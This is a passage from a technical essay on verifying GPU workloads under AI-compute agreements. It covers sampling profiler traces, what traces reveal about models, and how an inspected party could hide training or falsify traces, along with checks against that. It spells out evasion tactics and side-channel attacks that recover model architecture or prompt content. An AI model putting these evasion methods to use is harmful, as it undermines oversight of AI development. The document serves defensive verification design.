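The formula treats each window as a separate draw, but the eight GPUs in a server usually run the same job. Tracing all eight adds little work but often gives no more evidence of hidden training than tracing one. In that case, 64 traces from eight servers would give about a 34% chance of catching a 5% share, well short of 95%.

Tracing the whole site at one random moment has a similar problem. A party could use 5% of the site's GPU time by training on 500 GPUs all month or on all 10,000 GPUs for 36 hours. The trace would certainly include the training in the first case but would have only a 5% chance of including it in the second. Choosing a new GPU and a new time for each window gives the same chance of catching the training in both cases.

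The inspector can improve on purely random sampling by using OFU to choose windows. Training at 40% of peak requires high tensor-core activity, while decode normally shows much less. Suppose that 20% of the site's GPU-hours have high OFU and that all of the undeclared training is among them. If that training takes up 0.1% of the site's GPU-hours, it makes up 0.5% of the high-OFU group, so 598 windows would be enough instead of 2,995. The inspector should still record some windows outside the group, because a party could train slowly enough to keep its OFU low. Weights like Strobelight's would correct the overall estimate for the uneven sampling. The inspector would need the OFU readings before choosing windows and some reason to trust them, since they come from the party's machines.

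### Machines missing from the list

Random sampling can only pick GPUs on the inspector's list, so it cannot reveal work done on unlisted GPUs, however many windows the inspector profiles. If the list of 10,000 leaves out another 200 on the same site, those 200 could supply 144,000 chip-hours in a month, enough for 10²⁴ operations at the full 8-bit rate.

Honest companies also have incomplete lists of their machines. Guan and colleagues explain that it is difficult to monitor every machine in a production fleet because machines continually join and leave. In the 3,400-GPU job, Alibaba's monitors missed a failed network card because the card was in a new machine with out-of-date monitoring software.

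Using scheduler records instead of a list of machines can also leave out GPU time. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with 7,168 GPUs. They collected hardware readings every ten seconds for a month and matched them to the scheduler's job records. Before analyzing the data, they removed readings that didn't match any job, jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with average GPU utilization below 1%.

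Those exclusions make sense in a study of typical scientific work. In an inspection, though, a party could hide training in almost any of the excluded categories, for example by running it from a staff account or by starting a process that the scheduler doesn't know about. The inspector should draw the sample from a physical count of the GPUs, including idle and broken ones. If a chosen GPU is supposed to be switched off, someone should check that it is.

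### Work that changes when recording starts

Ordinary profilers give the program some warning. EROICA schedules each recording to start a few steps ahead so that every process can join, which would give about ten seconds' notice in a job with 3.5-second steps. The profiler also runs inside the process it records, so the program can detect when profiling starts.

A prepared party might need less time than that. It would have to save the example training job's weights and Adam's two running averages, which total 96 GB at 32 bits, or 12 GB on each of eight GPUs. If each GPU can copy 25 GB per second to the machine's main memory, this takes about half a second. The party could then load 16 GB of weights into a serving program that was already waiting. Ten seconds would probably be enough to replace the training job with a convincing server.

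Profiling is also harder in practice on serving machines, because people using a chatbot would notice the 20-second pause that Alibaba's training customers accept after a recording. A serving team would want to move users to other machines first, so it would need more advance notice, and the move would change the work on the chosen GPU. Shorter recording windows should reduce the pause, because the profiler has less data to write.

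The inspected party could instead record all the time and let the inspector choose windows afterwards. Each machine might keep the last ten minutes of its trace, about 60 GB per GPU at 100 MB per second, and send the inspector a hash every minute. The inspector would then request five random seconds from those ten minutes, by which time the party could no longer change what the GPU had done. The party could still try to falsify the trace, but it would have to do so continuously and before knowing which part the inspector would read.

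Standard profilers can't profile a whole fleet. In the tests in *ARGUS* (2026), leaving PyTorch's profiler on made training steps 20–44% longer and eventually used up the memory. Nsight Systems led to invalid numbers in a training job on 8 GPUs and made a job on 32 GPUs hang. *ARGUS* presents a recorder for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that sends its data away as it collects it, so its memory use stays constant. The recorder slowed training by less than 2% in tests on 8 and 32 GPUs. An inspector would want similar measurements for serving, where shorter kernels can increase the overhead of tracing.

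A 2% slowdown across the 10,000-GPU site is equivalent to losing 144,000 GPU-hours a month. Making 2,995 separate recordings with a 20-second pause after each would lose about 8,500 GPU-hours, even if every pause stopped a job on 512 GPUs. Recording continuously on only a tenth of the machines would lose less GPU time, but the party would know which machines to avoid. An agreement might reasonably accept the 2% slowdown at sites where a hidden training run would be most dangerous and use surprise recording windows elsewhere.

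### What a hit or a clean record shows

Suppose a window on a declared serving GPU contains a backward pass with full-size weight gradients. Ordinary serving doesn't compute them, so the GPU's entry in the register is wrong or incomplete. The explanation may be innocent, such as a benchmark or research into how a model works. If one window in 1,000 on GPUs honestly declared as serving contains a backward pass, and a half-second window on a training GPU contains one 92% of the time, then the observation is about 900 times as likely if the GPU was training as if it was honestly declared.

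A clean window, meaning one without a backward pass, is good evidence that the GPU was not training at that moment, since a training GPU would produce one only 8% of the time. It is very weak evidence about the whole site. If 5% of the site's GPU time went to secret training, at least 95% of windows would still be clean. The inspector therefore has to combine many clean windows, and even then can only put an upper limit on undeclared training. After *n* clean windows, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that such training took up less than about 3/*n* of the listed GPUs' time. The limit is slightly higher if some windows can miss training. At the example site, 59 clean windows would still allow for up to 360,000 chip-hours of undeclared training, more than enough for a banned run of 10²⁴ operations.

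Innocent hits become a problem when the inspector is looking for very small shares of secret training. At a rate of one innocent hit per 1,000 windows, about three of the 2,995 windows in the table would show a backward pass at an honest site, as many as secret training at a 0.1% share would produce. The party should therefore declare benchmarks and research jobs in advance, with their GPUs and times, so that the inspector can check those hits and set them aside.

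A few unexplained hits would show that training took place but give only a rough idea of how much. Three hits in 100 windows suggest a 3% share, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 45,000 to 610,000 chip-hours. The banned run at the 8-bit rate needs 140,000 chip-hours, well inside that range. The inspector could narrow the range by recording more windows on the same machines and by estimating the job's size from its communication groups.

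## What a trace gives away about the model

An inspector wants to know what type of work ran, but a full trace also reveals details of the model that companies often keep secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, notes that the developers of the most widely used language models often withhold even the number of weights. An honest party therefore has good reasons to remove fields from a trace before sharing it, and a dishonest one can give the same reasons.

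### Recovering the example model from six rows

The invented excerpt below lists the matrix products in a prefill of one 8,192-token prompt, traced with shape recording on. Rows 1 to 5 repeat 32 times before row 6 appears.

| Row | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8192 × 4096 | 4096 × 6144 |
| 2 | 8192 × 4096 | 4096 × 4096 |
| 3 | 8192 × 4096 | 4096 × 14336 |
| 4 | 8192 × 4096 | 4096 × 14336 |
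| 5 | 8192 × 14336 | 14336 × 4096 |
| 6 | 1 × 4096 | 4096 × 128256 |

Every layer starts and ends with 4,096 numbers per token, so the model's width is 4,096. The 32 repetitions are its layers.

The attention layout can be worked out from rows 1 and 2. The operation in row 1 produces the queries, keys and values together, in 6,144 columns. Attention's output is as wide as the queries, and row 2 shows that this width is 4,096. That leaves 2,048 columns, or 1,024 each for the keys and values, so the model has four query heads for every key-value head. If each head has the common size of 128, there are 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

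The second matrix in each row holds weights. Rows 1 to 5 add up to 218 million weights per layer, or 7.0 billion across 32 layers. The output table in row 6 and an input table of the same size bring the total to 8.0 billion.

According to *ProfInfer*, a paper on profiling language models, Llama-type models differ most fundamentally in their number of layers, width and number of attention heads, apart from training data and maximum context length. Someone reading a trace could use these numbers to recognize a public model. Wang and colleagues list four models with widths of 4,096, 3,584, 5,120 and 2,048, so a single trace row showing the width would be enough to tell them apart.

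A full trace discloses more than the architecture:

| Property | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Number format | Kernel names such as `matmul_bf16` |
| Batch size | Rows of the first matrix in decode |
| Parallel arrangement | Communication groups, and matrices cut into equal parts |
| Efficiency | Durations compared with the GPU's peak rates |
| The party's own optimizations | Names of custom kernels, and which operators they merge |

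Efficiency is commercially sensitive because a rival who knew the batch size and how long each decode step takes could estimate the cost of producing each token.

### What a trace normally leaves out

A trace records operations and their sizes, and its step labels can show prompt lengths. It does not normally contain weight values, training data or the text that users send.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the content of a prompt affects which experts process it. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's Nsight to count the threads in each expert's activation kernel, a count that closely tracked the number of tokens the expert received. They trained a classifier on 8,000 examples to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health prompt mentioned. For short prompts that followed a known template, it was right 99.8% of the time on DeepSeek-V2-Lite,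 which has 64 experts per layer.

The attack was weaker on free-form prompts. Even with exact token counts from the model's own software, the classifier was right 57% of the time for short prompts and 69% for long ones. On a model with only four experts per layer, it was right less than 10% of the time, though random guessing would be right less than 1%. An ordinary kernel record includes enough launch information to calculate the thread count, so a trace of similar software could reveal the same information. A fused kernel that handles all the experts together would normally hide the separate counts, and a batch of prompts from many users would mix their counts together.

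Measuring a GPU from outside doesn't necessarily protect a model's secrets better than collecting a trace. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted model parameters by measuring a GPU's physical emissions at close range. They also report exploratory evidence that emissions measured 100 cm away, through glass, leak information about a language model's settings and weights.

### Identifying a model from totals

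A profiler summary can identify a model even if it omits the order of the kernels. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026) present an attack that first appeared in 2023. They ran 90 architectures, mostly image models with some language models such as BERT and GPT-2, on two NVIDIA GPUs. They used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, to record how often each type of kernel ran and its total, average, shortest and longest times. Each profile covered ten runs of the model.

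The researchers trained several classifiers on three-quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The table shows how well the best one, a random forest, told 60 PyTorch models apart using only some of the fields. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

| Fields kept | Architectures identified |
|---|---|
| All fields | 100% |
| Kernel totals | 100% |
| Totals for CUDA calls on the CPU | 100% |
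| Clock speeds, temperature and power | 61% |
| Only which kernels and events appeared | 52% |

Three timing figures from two types of kernel were enough for 100% accuracy. Removing most of a profile's fields may therefore protect very little if precise times remain.

The attack worked best when the classifiers were trained and tested on profiles from the same GPU. When they were trained on profiles from one GPU and tested on profiles from the other, none identified more than 75% of the architectures. They could also choose only among architectures in their training data. Someone can therefore match totals to a known design, but recovering the dimensions of a new one would be harder.

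In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models using only power and temperature readings. They took about seven readings a second for two minutes on an NVIDIA A40. Their classifier identified which of four families a model came from with 89% accuracy on average. In the two families with several models, it then identified the number of layers or attention heads every time. They tested eight public models with at most about 3 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence of whether the method would work on a large secret model.

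A leaked architecture can help an attacker fool a model as well as imitate it, so an inspected party might have both security and commercial reasons to keep it secret. In the same study, the researchers used the leaked architecture to build substitutes for two image models, then designed inputs to fool the substitutes. Those inputs also fooled the original models in an average of about 93% of attempts.

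### Ways to disclose less

**Tensor shapes and calling code** are easy to leave out of a trace, since PyTorch omits both by default. Without them, an inspector can still look for backward and optimizer kernels, follow their order and measure how often a training step repeats. But it is harder to tell a matrix multiplication that computes a weight gradient from one in the forward pass.

This also doesn't hide the model's size. Each decode step has to read all of an ordinary model's weights, so its duration puts an upper limit on their size. Siavashi and colleagues measured a 5.27 ms step for Llama 3 8B. At 3.9 TB per second, a step that long can read at most 20.6 GB, or about 10 billion 16-bit weights, which is not far above the true 8 billion.

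Anwar and colleagues suggest reporting times less precisely. That would help only a little here, because a reader could still calculate the average step time by counting the steps in a long window. They also suggest adding dummy computations, which an inspector could hardly accept, because undeclared work could hide among them.

**Replacing kernel names with agreed classes** hides names that describe the party's optimizations. This is practical because most language models share a small set of kernels for matrix products, attention, mixture-of-experts layers and sampling, according to *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026). *PipeWeave* (2026) uses similar classes to break down the running time of a 32-billion-weight model, with separate classes for normalization, activation functions and all-reduce.

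Both papers concern serving, so an agreement would have to add classes for backward attention, gradient exchange and optimizer updates. It would also need a class for cache writes. With these classes and the order of the kernels, an inspector could still run most of the tests for training and serving. However, the inspected party could assign a backward kernel to the wrong class, so the inspector would need to check the assignments against compiler maps or source code and limit how much time the party can put under "other".

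**Reporting only the total time per class** also removes the order of the kernels. An inspector can still check for backward or optimizer work if those classes are reported separately. Otherwise, the totals can look almost the same for training and prefill. In the training excerpt from the first section, attention takes 45 ms in the forward pass, about 22% as long as the matrix products, and 160 ms over the forward and backward passes together, about 26% as long. An inspector could not safely base a decision on that difference. Totals also don't reliably separate prefill from decode, since the two share most kernel types.

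An agreed program can analyse the full trace, with no fields removed, on a machine both sides trust, so the party doesn't have to hand over the file. However, the inspector can't follow up an unexpected pattern unless the program allows it.

Confidential computing could protect the analysis from the machine's owner. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of 4–8% for an H100 in this mode under particular workloads. Analysing a stored file doesn't require a GPU, so this overhead would matter only if the profiled job also had to run in the protected mode. The survey also describes attacks that extracted secrets, including encryption keys, from protected programs on Intel processors. An offline computer in a room that both sides guard might be safer.

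**Releasing only a yes-or-no answer** discloses the least. The trusted machine could apply one test, such as whether the window contains a full-size weight gradient, and report the result. The two sides would have to fix the question in advance, because the answers to 13 freely chosen questions could identify one width out of 8,192 possibilities. The machine would also need a third answer, "unable to tell", or a trace full of unreadable kernels would count as a "no". No published system appears to do this for GPU traces.

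### Penrose and its assumptions

The most developed example of private profiling is *Penrose*, the system from McDougall and colleagues that samples many users' GPUs for chip designers.

Each user's computer identifies kernels by a hash of their compiled code and combines the hashes from a sequence of 10,000 kernels into a fingerprint of the program. It then collects hardware-counter readings into a histogram, encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender. A server adds up the histograms from many users without decrypting them. This works because the encryption has the following property:

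Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

The server can multiply the encrypted values to get an encrypted sum, which only the chip designer can decrypt. The designer therefore sees totals but not any one user's contribution.

These totals can still show what kind of work ran. For Llama 3 405B, the tensor cores were about 60% active and memory 22% active during prefill, compared with 6% and 49% during decode. A joint histogram of the two readings shows prefill and decode as separate clusters. It doesn't record the order of the readings, so three bursts of prefill lasting 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds look the same as one burst of 4.1 seconds. McDougall and colleagues leave out the order deliberately, because the timing of requests could help identify a user. The experiment covered only serving. Training would probably fall near the prefill cluster, so an inspector couldn't rely on this histogram to detect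 it.

The larger problem is that *Penrose* assumes users have no reason to lie.

| Assumption in *Penrose* | What changes in an inspection |
|---|---|
| Users send genuine readings | The party can invent them |
| Users choose whether to take part | The party can leave out its training machines |
| Nobody knows who sent a histogram | The inspector must know which chips it covers |
| Many people run the same programs | A hidden training job may be the only one of its kind |
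| Developers can disguise the hashes of their kernels | A known training kernel becomes unrecognizable |
| The two servers do not share data secretly | This can still hold if independent organizations run them |

McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that users could submit fake data. They consider cryptographic proofs of validity too slow for their system and suggest that H100s could sign the counter readings instead. A signature could show that a real GPU produced the readings, but users could still submit signed readings from a harmless job and withhold the others.

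### Secrets and checks in the same fields

Removing a field from a trace to protect a secret also makes the trace easier to falsify, because a cheater then has fewer fields to keep consistent.

| Field removed | Secret it protects | Check that becomes impossible or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Input shapes | Width, attention layout and batch size | Whether a product could finish in the recorded time |
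| Kernel names | The party's optimizations | Whether the kernels match the declared software |
| Calling code | Structure of the program | Whether the records match source code the inspector has read |
| Order and start times | When requests arrived | Whether the phases follow one another correctly |
| Durations | Efficiency and model size | Whether the work exceeds the GPU's physical limits |
| Message sizes and groups | Parallel arrangement | Whether logs from different GPUs agree |

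Once a trace has left the site, the inspected party can't confirm that the inspectors, who may come from a rival state, have deleted every copy. But the detail in a trace can also help an honest party. If a benchmark causes a false alarm, a full trace could clear it up much faster than a table of totals.

Inspectors need checks that the party can't easily satisfy with invented data. A "yes" from a sealed machine may also not be enough to persuade other governments that a violation took place. But inspectors also benefit from holding fewer secrets, because it makes them less attractive to spies and harder to accuse of leaking.

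How much to remove from a trace could therefore depend on the model. A company that serves a model with public weights has no architecture to hide, though it may still want to protect its kernels and efficiency. For a secret model, the full trace could stay on the trusted machine, and the inspector could receive an answer of "yes", "no" or "unable to tell" for each window. A "yes" or "unable to tell" would entitle the inspector to see the ordered list of kernel classes and, if questions remained, the full trace under supervision. The inspector could use the hash received when the window ended to check whether anyone had changed the full trace since then.

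## How a trace could be falsified and what that leaves inconsistent

The inspected party normally runs the profiler on its own machines and hands over the file. It could edit the file before handing it over, or substitute a different one. Some false traces will exceed a physical limit or disagree with other records. But a genuine trace of permitted work passes all such checks, even if it was recorded on another machine or another day.

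### Where the party's control ends

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that the inspected party controls from the parts it doesn't. The party controls PyTorch, CUPTI, the driver and the operating system because they run on a host computer it administers. It doesn't control the GPU's circuits. The manufacturer signs the GPU's firmware (the built-in software that manages the chip), so the party normally doesn't control that either.

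Everything the GPU measures reaches the trace through the party's software. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* that after a kernel finishes, the hardware counter values go into a buffer in the host's memory, and a closed NVIDIA library turns them into the figures that a profiler reports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. Management software, including NCCL, already describes a cluster in detail, but O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether regulators could rely on it without making tampering easy.

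Trace files have no built-in protection against tampering. PyTorch writes them as unsigned plain JSON text, and NVIDIA does not appear to offer signing for Nsight Systems reports. Signing the file on the same host would add little, since whoever controls the host could alter the trace before signing it.

### Four kinds of falsification

A party can falsify a trace by omitting records, relabeling them, inventing them, or substituting a genuine trace of other work. All four methods misreport what the GPU did. Disguising the work is a separate problem, because the party changes the work itself and the trace may be accurate.

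Someone falsifying a trace can omit single rows, processes, GPUs or whole windows. If they deleted the backward and optimizer rows from a trace of the example training job, the GPU would appear to stop for 1.3 s in every 1.97 s step, because the forward pass takes only 0.66 s. Omitting an entire machine leaves no such gap in the remaining files. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this kind of selective reporting and argue that a verifier needs to know which devices a cluster included.

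Relabelling changes the names, shapes or phase labels of a trace's rows, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Training runs three large matrix multiplications for each weight matrix, while prefill runs one. If a 16,384-token training step were relabelled as prefill, the server would seem to have processed 49,152 prompt tokens in 1.97 s, and its request log would need to contain them. The attention timings would also be inconsistent with prefill, because backward attention takes about 2.5 times as long as forward attention for the same tokens.

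In a substitution, every row is real but comes from different work, a different machine or a different time. The file may list the wrong GPU model or software version, and the matrix sizes may not fit the declared model. But if the party recorded the declared server running on an identical GPU, the file may contain no inconsistencies.

An invented trace has to be consistent in far more places. At 67,000 kernels per second, the earlier estimate for decode, a five-second window needs 335,000 kernel records and matching launches. Nobody could write those by hand, but software might be able to generate them. Wang and colleagues' performance model, built to compare chip designs, predicted kernel durations with an average error of 8.3% and the total time of Llama 3.1 8B runs on vLLM with an error of 2.0%. A model like this could help an inspector find implausible durations or help a forger avoid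 them.

### Checking the numbers

The inspector should assume that the party knows every check in advance. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that two states that distrust each other would both insist on examining the detection method. A party could then test a false trace against the method before handing it over. The checks are still worth running because they catch careless edits and accidental recording errors, and force a forger to keep many more fields consistent.

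The simplest check compares the implied arithmetic with the chip's peak rate. Here is an invented row from a trace that supposedly shows prefill on the example H100:

| Start (ms) | Kernel | Input shapes | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412.6 | matmul_bf16 | 16384 × 14336 and 14336 × 4096 | 1.3 |

The product requires:

2 × 16,384 × 14,336 × 4,096 = 1.92 × 10¹² operations

Finishing the kernel in 1.3 ms would require 1,480 TFLOP/s, but the H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s. At that peak, the kernel would take 1.9 ms. The limit varies with clock speed, but not by 50%.

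An inspector who used the datasheet's sparse figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s would wrongly accept this row. The party might also claim that the product used 8-bit numbers. That would explain the duration but contradict the kernel's name, so the inspector would have to ask whether the claim or the name was wrong.

The same approach works for memory. The table gives three more invented records for the example model.

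| Record | What it implies | Limit or expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A 9 ms decode step for 64 requests, each with 4,096 cached tokens | Reading 50.4 GB at 5.6 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| 200 such requests in the cache at once | 123 GB in use, including the weights | 80 GB |
| A 9.6 ms cache write for 16,384 tokens in one layer | Moving 134 MB at 14 GB per second | About 0.04 ms at the full memory rate |

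The first two records are impossible if the weights and cache use 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers for both, the decode step would have to read only 25.2 GB, which takes 7.5 ms, so the 9 ms would be plausible. The inspector therefore needs to know the declared number format before applying the limit. Small kernels can also exceed the memory rate by reading data that is still in the GPU's on-chip cache, so the check is more reliable for whole decode steps than for short kernels.

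The cache write is possible but about 240 times too slow, and its duration matches that of the optimizer update in the example training job. A slow kernel is weaker evidence than an impossible one, since bad software or interference from other work can slow a kernel down. The inspector should check how often the slow kernel recurs and ask for its code.

Durations also have to be consistent with one another. Kernels with the same shape should take similar but not identical times, and a matrix product over twice as many tokens should take roughly twice as long. If a long series of durations repeats exactly, someone has probably copied a stretch of the trace.

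When a job runs on several GPUs, the inspector can also check that the GPUs' logs agree on the collective operations. This exposes a party that removes the gradient exchanges from one GPU's log, but not one that removes the same entries from every log. The comparison is therefore much stronger if the inspector already holds hashes of some logs or collected one of them independently.

### Gaps and tokens

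An inspector can compare the decode steps in a trace with the server's output. Suppose a five-second trace shows the example GPU serving 64 requests at once, with a decode step every 15 ms. Decoding for the full five seconds would take 333 steps and produce about 21,300 tokens, but this trace has 200 steps, followed by two seconds with no kernels.

The 200 steps could have produced 12,800 tokens. If the party's billing log records 21,300 tokens from this GPU, no decode steps account for the other 8,500, and the trace is probably missing records. If the log records 12,800, it matches the trace, but the inspector still has to find out why the GPU was idle for two seconds with 64 requests waiting, since that is long enough for a complete step of the example training job.

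An inconsistency may have an innocent explanation, such as dropped records (which CUPTI counts), a kernel that was still running when the window closed, or a pause while the server loaded something. Speculative decoding can also produce more than one token per request per step, so the inspector would need the number of accepted tokens for each step.

The inspected party also supplies the billing log. An inspector can avoid relying on it by sending requests and counting the tokens in the answers. Without speculative decoding, a 1,000-token answer needs one prefill and 999 decode steps, wherever they run.

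### What researchers have tested

No one appears to have published a test of forged profiler traces. The physical limits above are well established, but the share of forgeries they would catch is unknown.

The nearest evidence comes from billing. Companies charge for the "reasoning" tokens that a model generates before its answer, which customers often can't see. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three systems for auditing the token counts. One system makes the provider commit to hashes of the reasoning text, which prevents later changes but doesn't show that the model ever generated the text. Under that system, a dishonest provider could overstate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. Rejecting exact duplicates hardly helped, since a slightly modified version of one attack still inflated the count by 537%, down from 550%.

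Hoque and colleagues conclude that any audit has this weakness if its evidence comes from the audited party. That includes audits based on profiler traces, but the percentages they report don't carry over. The auditing systems checked only whether text and token counts looked plausible, whereas a GPU trace must also be consistent with fixed limits on arithmetic and memory.

Researchers have also studied forged records of training, but not at the kernel level. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes a scheme called proof of learning, in which a developer saves model checkpoints and the batches of data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the training and tests whether each new checkpoint is close enough to the saved one. A forger tries to construct a different training history that ends at the same model and still passes the test. An inspector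 who has only a profiler trace can't repeat the training, because the trace contains neither the weights nor the data.

An inspector can't use detection rates from tests of workload detectors to estimate the chance of catching a forged trace, because those tests use genuine measurements. The 680 adversarial recordings from Gargiulo and Kulp and the 20 families of evasion in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* all involve real readings of disguised work. Both papers treat forged or replayed readings as a separate threat, and Gargiulo and Kulp say that no improvement to a classifier can detect them. The software *Wave*, by sept-usc, checks a claimed model size against counter readings and includes tests with false claims about size, but none with false readings.

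### Establishing freshness and origin

Even a perfectly consistent trace does not show which machine produced it or whether it comes from the requested window. A party that ran its declared server honestly for one hour could keep 720 genuine five-second traces. Each would pass all the checks above, whatever the party's GPUs were doing when it submitted the trace.

Hashes solve only part of this problem. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) link hardware measurements in a chain of hashes so that anyone can detect a later change. They acknowledge that against a privileged attacker the chain also needs a hardware root of trust, a protected component that vouches for the first record. Similarly, the hash an inspector receives at the end of a window shows that the file has not changed since then, but the file may already have been false.

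Unannounced requests leave the party less time to prepare a false trace. If the inspector names a GPU and demands a hash of the trace within seconds of the recording window's end, the party can't spend a day building a file that matches that window's request logs. It could still have old traces ready, or quickly swap the training job for a real serving job before recording starts. The inspector has to trust that the profiler ran on the named GPU and that the party had no earlier warning.

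**A random challenge** makes it easier to recognize an old trace presented as new, because a new trace would contain work that nobody could have predicted. For example, the inspector could send the server three prompts, each with a random length from 1,000 to 4,999 tokens. There are 64 billion possible sequences of lengths, so a stored trace would almost certainly not contain the right one.

A challenge can also require a minimum amount of arithmetic. Suppose the inspector sends a random seed from which the GPU generates two matrices, A and B, each 8,192 by 8,192. Their product C takes 1.1 × 10¹² operations, or at least 1.1 ms on the H100. The inspector can check C without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random vector x of zeros and ones and testing whether:

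A(Bx) = Cx

This check takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes one round with probability at most one half. Five rounds, the number Monfared and colleagues used, would therefore miss at most one wrong answer in 32. Real GPU results contain rounding errors, so the inspector must allow a small difference. A single product finishes too quickly to time over a network, but a chain of 1,000, each depending on the last, would take at least 1.1 s.

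Monfared and colleagues also designed a challenge for memory. The inspector first places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At a random later time, it sends a new random number, and the GPU must return a hash of that number combined with the stored data. If the inspected party has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives late. For a 25 GB block and a 50 GB/s link, copying the data back would add half a second, compared with the 7 ms that the H100 needs to read it locally.

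On the example GPU, the server's weights and cache take up 50.4 GB, so a 25 GB block would leave less than 5 GB free. The example training job needs 12 GB per GPU for its 32-bit weights and Adam averages alone. A correct, on-time answer would therefore be evidence that the GPU was not holding the training job's data in memory along with the server's data and the block. It would not rule out training between challenges if the party had time to move the job's data out before each challenge and back afterward.

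These challenges can show that a suitable GPU did some work at a certain time, but the rest of the trace may still be false. The party could add the challenge to an older trace, or send it to another GPU. Monfared and colleagues considered several arrangements, from a trusted host with an untrusted GPU to one where neither is trusted. They describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proof. They also propose recognizing the hardware by small numerical differences between GPU models, but an identical GPU elsewhere would give the same result.

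Telling GPUs of the same model apart requires a property that varies from chip to chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's processors takes to reach different regions of memory. On an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the pattern stayed stable through six hours of full load, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles. An inspector who had measured a chip in person could later ask for the pattern again. That would help identify the chip that answered, but the inspector would still need evidence that the same chip produced the trace and that the inspected party had not returned a saved pattern.

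**Inspector-run collection** prevents the party from editing the file. Inspectors would start their own copy of the profiler and take the output away, or at least hash it. They would still depend on the driver and operating system to report GPU activity accurately, unless they had installed clean copies of both. They would also have to trust that the party had not moved forbidden work elsewhere before the inspection.

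Inspectors could run a short training job of their own to test whether their recorder lists backward kernels and optimizer updates at all. Passing doesn't guarantee that the recorder will catch everything. Kimpson tested two faulty versions of his supply-current monitor on known training. The test exposed one, but the other detected the known training and still missed training hidden alongside inference.

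Signed logs and attested software (software whose identity a protected chip certifies) would reduce this dependence on the host. However, *TPMSpy* (2026) points out that a valid log can lack an event if nothing measured it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) adds that a validly signed report may be a replay of an earlier one unless the verifier checks the data tied to its request.

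## Checking a trace against hardware counters

A GPU's hardware counters don't depend on kernel names or on the labels that PyTorch writes, so an inspector can use them to check a trace. If the trace shows a minute of text generation and the counters show twice as much arithmetic as that text requires, one of the two records is wrong.

### What each tool reads

NVIDIA has three main tools for checking a trace against hardware counters. Nsight Compute reads the counters for one kernel at a time. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) reads totals for a whole GPU while it works. NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library) supplies coarse telemetry, including most of the figures administrators see when they check on a GPU.

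| | Nsight Compute | DCGM | NVML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One kernel | One GPU | One GPU |
| Usual rate | One set of counts per kernel | Once a second, or up to about ten times | About once a second |
| Content | Instructions, bytes moved, tensor-core activity, reasons for waiting | Share of time that tensor cores and memory are active, traffic between GPUs | Utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to the CPU |
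| Slowdown | 1,200–5,300% in one system | Very small | Too small to measure |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual under Nsight Compute, a figure it gives for a system called Wave. At that rate, a 15 ms decode step for 64 users would take 0.2 to 0.8 s, so Nsight Compute is too slow to leave running on a busy server.

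NVML's figures are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Its "GPU utilization" is the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, however little of the GPU that kernel used, so a training job and a decode server can both show nearly 100%.

Nsight Systems can sample some counters for the whole GPU while it records a timeline. At EROICA's rate of 10,000 samples per second, the 1.6-millisecond multiplication in the training excerpt would get about 16 samples. A 36-microsecond decode kernel would usually get none, so the counts could describe a decode step but not the kernels in it.

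### Why per-kernel counts come from another run

A GPU can count only a few types of event at once. To collect more, Nsight Compute normally saves the memory that a kernel will change, runs the kernel, restores the memory and runs the kernel again with different counters switched on. It runs kernels one at a time and, by default, empties the caches before each pass and holds the clock at its base speed. The counts therefore come from a kernel that ran alone, often more slowly than in the original job, and without data that an earlier kernel had left in the cache.

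AMD's tools have similar limits. Kurzynski and colleagues collected two or three counters at a time on their MI300X GPUs. Collecting them forced the kernels to run one after another, which removed the overlap between computation and communication and made the recorded times invalid. So they took the times from one run and the counts from others, then matched them using labels for each operation, layer and iteration.

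Engineers can treat the runs as interchangeable because they all execute the same program. An inspector can't assume that, because the inspected party could record a training-free trace in one run and collect the counters from a harmless server in another. Per-kernel counts are still useful for identifying a suspicious kernel, such as a renamed Adam update, from its memory traffic, but they don't show when or how often that kernel ran during the original job.

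### Counters under confidential computing

Software on shared machines often can't read the counters. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains that administrators often disable access because counter values can leak information about other users' work.

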